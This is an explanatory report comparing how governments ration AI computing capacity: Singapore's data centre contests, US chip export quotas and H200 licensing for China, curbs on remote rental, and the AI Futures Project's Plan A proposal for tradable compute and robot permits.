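Besides efficiency and green energy, applicants had to offer strategic and economic benefits. Strategic benefits included better international connections and, in the second call, a stronger position for Singapore in AI. For economic benefits, applicants stated how much they would invest and spend, and what else they would bring, such as research or training. Officials judged all of this "holistically", and the announcements describe the winners' merits in general terms without giving scores. Companies with an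 unusually valuable proposal can also approach EDB through a separate scheme.

IMDA's *Pilot Data Centre* confirms that the four pilot awards became final. The 2026 awards were still provisional when EDB announced them. All four new data centres will be on Jurong Island, an industrial area where the state agency JTC is preparing a low-carbon data centre park. Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres* reports that the park covers 20 hectares and could have a capacity of 700 MW.

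An award limits how much electricity an operator can use, but the operator decides how to use it. Leaving cooling aside, 200 MW could run about 150,000 H100s, and the operators can later get more computing capacity from the same award by installing more efficient chips. This suits a government that wants to save power, but it would be a loophole if the government wanted to limit AI.

The pilot took 235 days from the closing date to the result, about as long as the FCC's early auctions and a third as long as its comparative hearings. Comparative selection evidently doesn't have to be slow if officials can decide without a quasi-judicial hearing. The wait between contests was longer. In July 2023 EDB and IMDA aimed to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months, but it took them 37 months. In 2028, 18 to 24 months after the second call, they plan to review whether a third is needed.

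In a written answer to parliament that March, the digital ministry said that Singapore has no fixed upper limit on data centre capacity and works within its resources and climate commitments (MDDI, 2026). Companies that want to build therefore depend at least as much on when the government releases capacity, and how much, as on how it chooses among them. Hazlett and colleagues complain that the same is true of spectrum.

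### Why officials judged merit instead of price

EDB and IMDA didn't ask applicants to bid a price. The published criteria don't explain why, but the benefits the agencies asked for suggest a reason. In an auction, the site goes to the company that expects the most profit from it. The agencies wanted things that mostly help others, such as undersea cables, research with local partners and trials of low-carbon fuels. A company that offered more of these could easily lose to a higher bidder.

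Singapore does use auctions, and since 1990 it has auctioned the right to own a car. IMDA, which also manages spectrum, auctioned mobile frequencies in 2017 but chose the first nationwide 5G operators in 2020 by comparing their proposals.

Officials could also combine the two methods. Suppose two foreign companies want the same site. Company A expects profits worth $100 million from it and would bring Singapore other benefits worth $20 million. Company B expects profits worth $80 million and would bring other benefits worth $60 million. The example leaves out rent for the land, which would be the same for both.

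| Method | Winner | Payment ($ million) | Other benefits ($ million) | Total for Singapore ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction on price alone | A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Selection on benefits alone | B | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Auction with credit for benefits | B | 60 | 60 | 120 |

In the price auction, A wins by paying just over the $80 million B is willing to bid. If the award is based on benefits, B wins, which is the better outcome, but it pays nothing. With a credit, each company's score is its bid plus the value of its benefits. A can score at most $120 million, so B wins with a bid of about $60 million.

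A credit would require officials to put a value on research partnerships and cable links. They already weigh these against each other when they compare applications, so the extra work would mainly be writing down the figures, which losing applicants could then dispute. Requirements that are easy to measure don't need a credit. For example, the agencies could keep the PUE limit as a condition of entry and let everyone who meets it bid.

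Comparative selection also rewards applicants for promising too much. In DCD's 2022 article *Dissecting Singapore's pilot for green data centers*, Chris Street of the property firm JLL said that hydrogen, which the pilot's criteria named as a possible energy source, wasn't available on a production basis for anything as critical as a data centre. Four years later, all four winners of the second call promised to get more than half their power from green sources, a category that includes hydrogen, low-carbon ammonia and biomethane. An applicant who doubted that enough of these fuels would be available had good reason not to say so.

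Parliament dealt with part of this problem by passing the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. The bill lets IMDA turn the promises that won a company its capacity into licence conditions. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) justifies this by the scarcity of the land and power behind each award, which is close to the American argument for imposing public duties on broadcasters. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to S$1 million (about $785,000) or 10% of their annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is greater. The licence conditions generally won't apply to existing data centres, according to MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026).

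Every data centre with at least 3 MW of computing equipment will need a licence under the bill, including those that never entered a contest. This is mainly a safety licence, meaning one that goes to anyone who meets the conditions. But IMDA may also consider an applicant's importance to the economy, so it could use the licence to ration capacity.

### How much moved to Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, was an obvious place to build instead. *Singapore and Malaysia approach data centre development with different strategies*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes Malaysia as a beneficiary of the pause. Malaysia has since overtaken Singapore as the region's fastest-growing data centre hub, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Some of the builders are based in Singapore. One of them,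 DayOne, has raised 30 billion ringgit (about $7.3 billion) for data centres in Johor, according to Hsiao's *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (2026).

The number of megawatts that moved is harder to estimate, because a company that builds in Johor doesn't have to reveal whether it would otherwise have built in Singapore. Singapore's own approvals allow a rough estimate. The 768 MW works out to about 154 MW a year if the government approved it evenly over five years, or about 256 MW a year if it approved all of it in the three years or so before the pause. At those rates, three years without approvals would have kept out between 460 and 770 MW, or more if demand had continued to rise.

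Malaysia's growth is on a larger scale. Its data centres were drawing 603 MW in June 2025 and had declared a maximum demand of 1,276 MW, according to Energy Commission figures in Newswav's *Liew*. These national totals include data centres unrelated to Singapore. Pinsent Masons puts the country's development pipeline at almost 13,000 MW, at least 16 times what the pause is likely to have kept out, but pipelines are a poor guide to what companies will build. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) cites the research firm Arizton's estimate of a 6,000 MW pipeline, with Malaysia in the lead.

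The pause probably helped Johor get started, but it can't explain most of the growth that followed. AI companies were looking for sites all over the world, and Malaysia offered land, power and tax allowances of 60% to 100% of qualifying investment. The law firm Reed Smith notes that Batam in Indonesia and Bangkok in Thailand also became data centre hubs. Rationing in Singapore did relocate some computing capacity, but the evidence doesn't show that every megawatt refused in one country is built in a neighbouring one.

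Singapore's officials also wanted some of this to happen. They said one merit of the pilot's winners was that these companies would link their computing capacity in Singapore with data centres abroad. A bank that needs fast connections to other banks can use a site in the city, while a company can train an AI model across the strait.

Whether relocation defeats a limit depends on the limit's purpose. Singapore wanted to save its own land and electricity, and a data centre in Johor uses neither. It also wanted to meet its climate commitments, which count emissions within its borders. The move may have been worse for the climate, though, because Singapore generates about 95% of its electricity from natural gas and Malaysia still burns a lot of coal. A government that limited computing capacity to slow the development of dangerous AI would gain almost nothing if the same developers rented chips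 across the border.

Relocating data centres to neighbouring countries gets harder as electricity demand and opposition grow there. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts that data centres could account for about 40% of Johor's electricity demand by 2035 (Hsiao, 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*). AsiaOne reports that a data centre complex in Johor has drawn the first protests of their kind in Malaysia. Thailand froze approvals for new data centres in 2026 while it worked on national standards. In the United States, legislators in at least six states, including New York and Georgia, introduced bills in early 2026 to pause construction. A pause in one state would mostly help its neighbours, but if many states adopted one, developers would have to build much farther away or build less.

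### What a grid connection shares with a frequency

Land, water and power connections share three features with spectrum that chips lack. They are fixed in place, whereas a company can ship a chip anywhere. Only users in the same place compete for them. Governments or regulated utilities already control many of them, so officials can allocate them without first taking them from a private owner.

Suppose a substation can supply another 100 MW during the hottest hours of the year, and two data centres each ask for 60 MW. Only one can have a full connection, much as only one station can use a channel in a given town. If the second agrees to use no more than 40 MW during those hours, both can connect. Similarly, many American AM stations have to reduce their power at night because their signals travel farther then.

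American utilities have traditionally handled connection requests in the order they arrive, which causes some of the problems the FCC had with its lotteries. Applying is cheap and a connection is valuable, so developers apply in several places for a single data centre, and some applicants only want to sell the site. The utility AEP Ohio had requests for about 30,000 MW. In 2025 state regulators let it charge new data centres for at least 85% of the power they ask for, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell to about 13,000 MW. Like a build-out milestone, the charge discourages applicants from holding capacity they don't plan to use, without an auction.

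A utility could also auction the substation's last 100 MW. The revenue would be a real scarcity rent, at least until somebody built another line. But if the utility kept the money, expanding the grid would reduce what it earned from the next auction, so regulators would have to make it spend the proceeds on new capacity or return them to customers.

### New power supply and federal land

New power stations and transmission lines can relieve the shortage, although they take years to build. Singapore's second call allowed for new supply by offering more than 200 MW if applicants found new sources of green energy. Water supply is also flexible, since most of the water Singapore supplies to data centres is NEWater, which is treated wastewater, according to MSE's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Data Centres' Use of Fresh Water* (2026). More efficient cooling in old buildings would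 free some power for computing. MDDI (2026) told parliament in September that upgrades to existing data centres could provide part of Singapore's future growth.

The main American proposal for a power auction is also meant to add supply. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., pays power stations in advance to be available when demand is highest. Its December 2025 auction fell 6,623 MW short of what it needed for 2027–28, largely because of data centres. The following month, the White House and a group of governors urged PJM to hold a special auction for 15-year contracts with new power stations, and to charge the cost to data centres that hadn't arranged their own supply. Unlike bidders for spectrum, the power companies would be competing to build new capacity.

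PJM's board also proposed in January 2026 that new data centres without their own power supply cut their use first in a shortage. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in October 2025 to consider similar rules nationwide for users above 20 MW. These users would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they needed, and those that agreed to cut their use on request would get a faster decision. Both plans would ration power by the terms of the connection instead of by the highest bid.

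Federal land looks more like spectrum, since the government owns it and can lease it for a limited period. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants, including Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and later invited proposals from companies. The Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases that October. Military leases generally have to bring in at least the land's fair market value, in cash or in kind, so the Air Force can compare proposals on merit while still getting fair value for the land.

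But the American government doesn't control access to land for data centres as Singapore's does. The federal government owns more than a quarter of the country, but most of that land is in the West, and the largest cluster of data centres is on private land in northern Virginia. A company that loses a contest for land on an Air Force base can buy private farmland instead, if a utility will connect the site.

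## US chip export quotas: allocation across borders

The United States can ration computing capacity in other countries because companies need its permission to ship advanced AI chips there, whereas Singapore can ration data centres because it controls the land. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives that permission through export licences. In January 2025, BIS capped how much computing power most countries could import over three years. It never enforced those quotas, but they are still the closest thing to a detailed quota system for computing capacity. Its later terms for sales to China also include a volume limit.

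### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, on the grounds that even small numbers could help the Chinese military. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, addressed exports of large numbers of chips to any country. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere and set different rules for three groups of countries.

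- **Close allies.** Companies based in the United States or 18 other places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- **Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau.** BIS kept its existing strict rules for these. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 such countries, among them China, Russia and Iran.
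- **Everyone else.** This middle group ran from India and Brazil to Switzerland and Malta. Each country had a cap on the chips that its ordinary buyers could import from 2025 to 2027.

The middle group mattered because AI companies look for cheap power, few obstacles to building and generous incentives. Harithas (2025) points out in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the places offering these may not reliably share American priorities and may be open to Chinese influence.

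BIS planned to fill each national cap on a first-come, first-served basis, the method American radio regulators used until 1925. It would presume in favour of applications until a country reached its cap, and refuse them after that. Unlike those regulators, BIS guarded against speculators by requiring applicants to show a purchase order or a firm contract, and by normally limiting licences to one year. It also promised to publish how much of each cap was left.

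The cap was the same for every country, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allotment as Malta, with half a million. A government could get up to twice as much by giving the United States security assurances.

### A national cap in H100s

BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP). To find it, take the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs up to about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

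TPP of an H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The national cap was 790 million TPP. At 15,832 TPP per H100, a country could import the equivalent of about 49,900 H100s over the three years. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the largest allotment for an approved company as 320,000 advanced GPUs. The rule sets that allotment at 5,064 million TPP, which implies nearly the same conversion, 15,825 TPP per chip.

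| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | Million TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by one buyer in a year without a licence | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025–27 | 790 | 49,900 |
| National cap with security assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 319,900 |

Purchases below the first limit didn't count towards the national cap, according to TecEx's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*.

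A country could have imported fewer B200s than H100s, about 22,000, because each B200 counts as about 36,000 toward the cap. An H200 counts the same as an H100 but has more and faster memory and runs many models better, so a company that understood this would have ordered H200s.

BIS wanted the middle group to be able to build any AI model except the most advanced, but the cap was probably too loose to keep those out of reach. An H100 in a training run achieves perhaps 40% of its peak speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. A cluster of 49,900 would take about 58 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which BIS proposed to control the finished model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less computation than that to train, according to Kaplan. A developer also needs computing capacity for experiments and for serving customers,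 so a country couldn't have caught up with Anthropic on 49,900 chips. But less than two years after BIS chose the cap, better algorithms had made it a weaker barrier than BIS expected.

### Companies that could exceed the cap

BIS offered larger allotments to data centre owners that met its standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. It called these owners validated end users and divided them into two kinds.

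A company based in an allied country could get a universal authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed group. It could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied countries, and at most 7% in any one non-allied country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could install up to 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's whole national cap.

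A company based elsewhere, except in an embargoed country, could apply for a national authorisation. Its allotment in each country rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, as the table shows. BIS set the allotments to keep such a company about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

These allotments did not count against the national caps, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms. Two nationally approved companies in India could have installed almost 640,000 H100s between them by 2027, while other Indian buyers shared 49,900. The caps therefore limited unapproved owners, and no country had a fixed total. For most buyers of large clusters, the rule would have worked partly as a safety licence, with a quota for those who didn't qualify.

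The FCC used to limit how much spectrum one mobile carrier could hold in a market. It wanted to preserve competition, whereas BIS wanted to influence where companies built their largest clusters.

### Withdrawal, and the first payment for a licence

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS rescinded most of it without setting new national caps.

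The Trump administration meanwhile negotiated terms for selling particular chips to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold for one of the main controls. The threshold didn't account for the chip's fast memory, which made it better at running AI models than its TPP suggested. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips in China. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not published any regulation implementing the agreement. China discouraged its companies from buying the H20, and the US government collected little money from the arrangement.

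### The H200 terms

The H200 has more than six times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). In December 2025, Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers and would receive 25%. In January 2026, BIS changed its policy on such licences from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

The volume limit allowed China to import no more than 50% of the number of chips sold in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. If Nvidia had sold a million chips to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 to Chinese ones. Unlike the caps in the AI Diffusion Rule, this limit rises automatically as American sales grow. It restricts China's purchases relative to America's, which is a sensible aim for a government that cares about its lead, but it doesn't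 keep China's computing capacity below any particular level.

The rule also required the Chinese purchaser to screen its own customers and an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, so bringing them to an American laboratory for testing also let the government charge a 25% tariff on them as imports.

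American buyers also got some priority. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill containing the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Congress left the act out of the final bill that December. BIS then adopted a weaker version, requiring exporters to show that sales to China would not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. That test at least addresses the right shortage, because H200s use high-bandwidth memory, and making a batch for China can take scarce memory from newer chips even if no American wants an H200.

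In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licences for certain chips, despite opposition from the White House, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) describes the bill as codifying important security requirements from the H200 rule.

### Two governments rationing one chip

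BIS approved many more H200s than reached China. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records, which the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that BIS approved nearly 900,000 chips in six months, including shipments to companies on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. If nearly all were H200s, the approvals for China came to about 18 times the national cap that BIS had set for India a year earlier.

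China's government then imposed its own limit. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) says several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending Chinese approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In mid-November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why or say whether it would resume.

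Officials had considerable discretion throughout. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The public would find it hard to check such an account because export licences are normally confidential, whereas the FCC publishes who holds each spectrum licence. Senior members of the relevant congressional committees can demand the information under a 2018 law, as the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power* explains. Mast released the China records under that law.

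### Remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often legally rent one abroad. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The same applies if a data centre starts doing so after buying the chips. BIS will decide on licences case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

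According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, counted across data centres that work together as one system. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, or 95 of the common eight-chip servers. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations on that many H100s would take more than ten years, so BIS is evidently trying to limit the running of models and smaller projects as well as frontier training. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would total about seven times the threshold.

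BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it thinks chips are likely to be diverted to China. American companies' data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporters file reports. The rule covers many of the data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and a foreign company there now needs American permission for its chips as well as Malaysian permission for its power.

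| Measure | Main limit or payment | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | National caps of 790 million TPP | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November |
| H20 agreement | 15% of revenue from sales in China | Little used; the H200 terms followed |
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers first | Left out of the defence act in December 2025 |
| H200 terms | Half of American sales; 25% tariff | Licences granted, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
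| AI Overwatch Act | Licences for certain chips | Approved by a House committee in January |
| Remote-access rule | Licence above 12 million TPP | In force; existing providers have until mid-February 2027 |

### Borders for frequencies and for chips

Each government licenses the frequencies used on its own territory, so the United States could keep China from using a band only by jamming it.

The allocation of satellite frequencies is closer to an international quota. A communications satellite over the equator needs an orbital position as well as frequencies, and for most of these the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) gives priority to the country that files first. Some countries filed for satellites that nobody intended to build, so the ITU set deadlines for using a position. In the 1980s its members also agreed to reserve at least one position in certain bands for every country,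 whatever its size. BIS's uniform caps resemble this plan, but they were maximums that BIS set for other countries on its own, while the plan guaranteed each country a minimum under a treaty the countries had negotiated.

The United States could set these quotas because it claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A chip made by TSMC can therefore need an American licence to be shipped from Taiwan to India. No radio regulator has comparable authority over transmitters abroad.

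Smuggled chips are harder to police than pirate radio transmitters, because a GPU can run in a rented building without broadcasting a signal that reveals its location. The Chip Security Act is meant to fix this by having chips report their approximate location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

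### Estimates of smuggling and rental

The best-known estimate of smuggling is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked from public reports, and nobody knows how much smuggling went unreported.

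In July 2025 the Financial Times, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved, reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in three months. At $40,000 to $60,000 a chip, that is about 17,000 to 25,000 chips, or 67,000 to 100,000 a year if the pace held. The think tank's estimate covers a different year, but this rate makes a figure of only 10,000 look unlikely. American prosecutors have documented smaller amounts, including at least $160 million of H100s and H200s in a case announced in December 2025.

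Remote rental is probably larger than smuggling, though the evidence is weaker. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That is about five or six times what Nvidia would earn from licensed sales to China at the latest quarterly rate, while 140,000 smuggled chips at $40,000 each would be worth $5.6 billion. But the forecast covers the whole rule, including the new licences for five countries, so some of the lost sales would be to customers with no Chinese connection. Technopolis News also reports critics' claim that as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue comes from China-linked demand, but does not explain how they calculated the figure.

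These figures suggest that a quota on shipments alone would have missed a large part of China's access. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let people everywhere keep using advanced models over the internet and focused on where the chips and models were stored. By November 2026, it had decided that the user mattered too. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the change as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on shipments.

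### Payment for a licence and auction revenue

The 25% tariff and an FCC auction both raise money when the government grants access to something scarce. For chips, the government creates the scarcity by limiting exports. Chinese buyers may then be willing to pay more than customers elsewhere, and the government, the chip maker or a reseller can collect the difference, called a scarcity rent.

Suppose an H200 sells for $30,000 outside China. The US government could auction a fixed number of export permits. With enough competing bidders, the permit price would equal the amount above $30,000 that a Chinese buyer would pay for the last permitted chip. The table compares this auction with a charge of 25% of the sale price.

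| Price in China | Permit price at auction | 25% charge | What Nvidia keeps after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33,000 | $3,000 | $8,250 | $24,750, so it sells elsewhere |
| $45,000 | $15,000 | $11,250 | $33,750 |
| $60,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |

With the charge, Nvidia needs a price of at least $40,000 in China to do as well as it does elsewhere, so at $33,000 the charge stops a sale the government was willing to allow. At $60,000, Nvidia keeps half of the scarcity rent. The charge is therefore a tax at a rate the president chose, and it does not measure the value of the permits. It would have raised about $600 million in the latest quarter if it had applied to the full sale price.

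If the US auctioned permits to export advanced American chips, only Nvidia and AMD would have much reason to bid, and two bidders can easily keep the price low. Letting Chinese companies bid would increase competition, but Congress would be unlikely to welcome a winner such as Alibaba. Australia and New Zealand both auctioned import licences in the 1980s, but many importers wanted those licences.

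The more serious problem is that BIS restricts chips because it thinks some exports are dangerous, while earning 25% on each export gives the government a reason to allow them. Congress saw a similar risk with spectrum when it barred the FCC from basing its view of the public interest mainly on expected revenue. A spectrum regulator that puts revenue first may sell licences on bad terms, but if BIS puts revenue first, it approves exports that it would otherwise have judged too risky.

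### The ban on export taxes

The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Critics of the H20 agreement argued that taking 15% of export revenue in return for a licence amounted to such a tax. They also cited a 2018 law that bars BIS from charging any fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay a share of their revenue, but they could not sell the chips without a licence. If that kind of consent were enough, the government could get round the ban on export taxes by making any export illegal and then selling permission. The payment would also be hard to defend as a fee for a service. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo and not on the exporter's use of the port, and a share of revenue likewise depends on the value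 of the chips sold.

The best reply for the H20 was that the chips came from factories in Asia. If Nvidia shipped them straight to China, it was not exporting them "from any State", so the clause might not apply. The ban on fees was still an obstacle.

The administration designed the H200 payment differently, as a tariff on chips entering the United States. This is a stronger legal position because the Constitution allows import duties, and a tariff is not formally a charge for considering a licence application. A challenger could still argue that chips which enter the country only for testing on their way to China are really exports, and that the court should look at what the duty does instead of what it is called. The argument is reasonable, but it is harder to find someone to make it, because the obvious challenger is the importer who pays the tariff, and that importer might lose its export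 licence if it won.

Spectrum auctions avoid these problems because Congress authorised them by statute and they involve no exports. The winner buys permission to transmit inside the United States.

### Leverage, a head start and Huawei

Supporters say quotas give the United States something to bargain with. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a government could double its cap by promising to protect chips, and a company could get several times as many chips by securing its data centres. BIS still uses the threat of restrictions this way, warning in the November rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Such threats work as long as most advanced chips depend on American technology.

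A quota can also preserve a head start. If chips reach rivals a year later, American companies and regulators have a year to use the strongest models first and find out how dangerous they are. Smuggling and remote rental shorten that lead, but they cost money and make large clusters harder to assemble. Technopolis News reports signs that the developers of all the leading Chinese AI models trained them on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. This is evidence that the controls leak badly, but it also suggests that Chinese developers found Chinese chips a poor enough substitute to make evading the controls worthwhile.

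Opponents reply that restrictions create customers for Huawei. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country." A Chinese company that can't buy an H200 has to use a Huawei chip instead, and the revenue helps Huawei improve its next chip. Countries in the capped middle group could have turned to Huawei too.

How much this matters depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that it could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025, which implies several hundred thousand, so Kessler's figure was probably too low. Some of Huawei's chips used dies that TSMC had made for an intermediary before discovering where they were going, and Huawei can't rely on that source again. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth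 memory, and BIS restricted exports of it to China in December 2024. Huawei has few chips to spare for Malaysia or Brazil while demand from its customers in China exceeds its supply.

The H200 episode weakens the argument that selling chips to China would keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. The United States offered the chips, and China's government held most of them at the border. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. If so, Huawei would have a protected market with or without American export controls. Looser controls would still have an effect, because China could let in enough H200s to cover its shortage and stop when Huawei caught up.

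## Plan A and other proposals to cap computing and sell permits

American export quotas limit how many chips other countries can buy. Under several proposals from 2026, governments would also limit computing capacity at home by issuing a fixed number of permits, making capacity scarce by law even when factories could supply more. The most ambitious of these plans would also cover robots and share the money from permit sales among all citizens.

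### Plan A's caps and permits

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Its sequel, Plan A, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. When Plan A was released in July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers think people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it. They put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo.

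Most of Plan A concerns AI research. Governments would inspect companies' data centres, make companies publish their training methods and stop them from using AI to improve AI at runaway speed. In the mid-2030s they would pause development at AI that matches top human experts. But even AI at that level could run factories that make chips and robots, and use those to build more factories. A large stock of chips would also make any later race to superintelligence much faster if the agreement broke down.

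The governments in the scenario therefore confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors can count the machines. They limit growth in the production of robots and computing capacity to fourfold a year. Companies need a permit for each new machine, and the permits are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded". In 2032 the United States caps robots at 80 million and computing capacity at 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a robot permit costs about $200,000.

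The price of a permit is the difference between what a robot is worth to its buyer and what it costs to make. If a robot costs $30,000 to build and will earn its owner $230,000 after running costs, bidders will pay up to $200,000 for the permit.

Fourfold growth would be a loose limit today, since sales of AI computing power have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. Five billion H100-equivalents is more than 300 times the world's stock in January 2026. If each used as much power as an H100, they would need about 8,000 gigawatts, roughly six times the capacity of all American power stations, so reaching that number would take much better chips as well as a great deal of new power. The cap would restrict growth, and the permits would have value, only if AI and robots sped up manufacturing about as much as the AI Futures Project expects.

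*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the responses, lists over-optimistic economics among the main criticisms. It concludes that the projections are too optimistic but not crazy, and that Plan A would still make sense with slower growth. That is probably true of the inspections and research rules, but not of the permit revenue.

### Fourfold growth or one doubling a year

80,000 Hours summarises the limit differently. It describes nations as "capping growth at one doubling per year", whereas fourfold annual growth is two doublings. In its summary, they do this through cap-and-trade, a system in which a government fixes the total number of permits and holders can trade them.

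The two figures probably measure different things. The scenario's limit applies to the production of machines, while the summary seems to describe the whole economy, since it also includes GDP growth of about 85% in 2032–33. An economy can grow more slowly than its stock of chips and robots because it also needs land, energy and raw materials. In the same summary, the number of AI workers doubles "once or twice a year", which is consistent with the fourfold figure, so fourfold is the number to use for the permits.

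It makes little difference in the long run whether the limit applies to yearly production or to the total in use. If factories make 1 unit in the first year, 4 in the second, 16 in the third and 64 in the fourth, the total rises from 1 to 5, then 21, then 85, so it soon grows about fourfold a year too.

### The citizen's dividend

In the scenario, the government pays the permit revenue to the public as a citizen's dividend, which reaches $45,000 in 2032. According to *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast with two of Plan A's authors, it later rises to $1 million a year and then $10 million by 2040. That is a more than 200-fold increase in eight years, with the dividend nearly doubling each year on average. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, so most people depend on the dividend.

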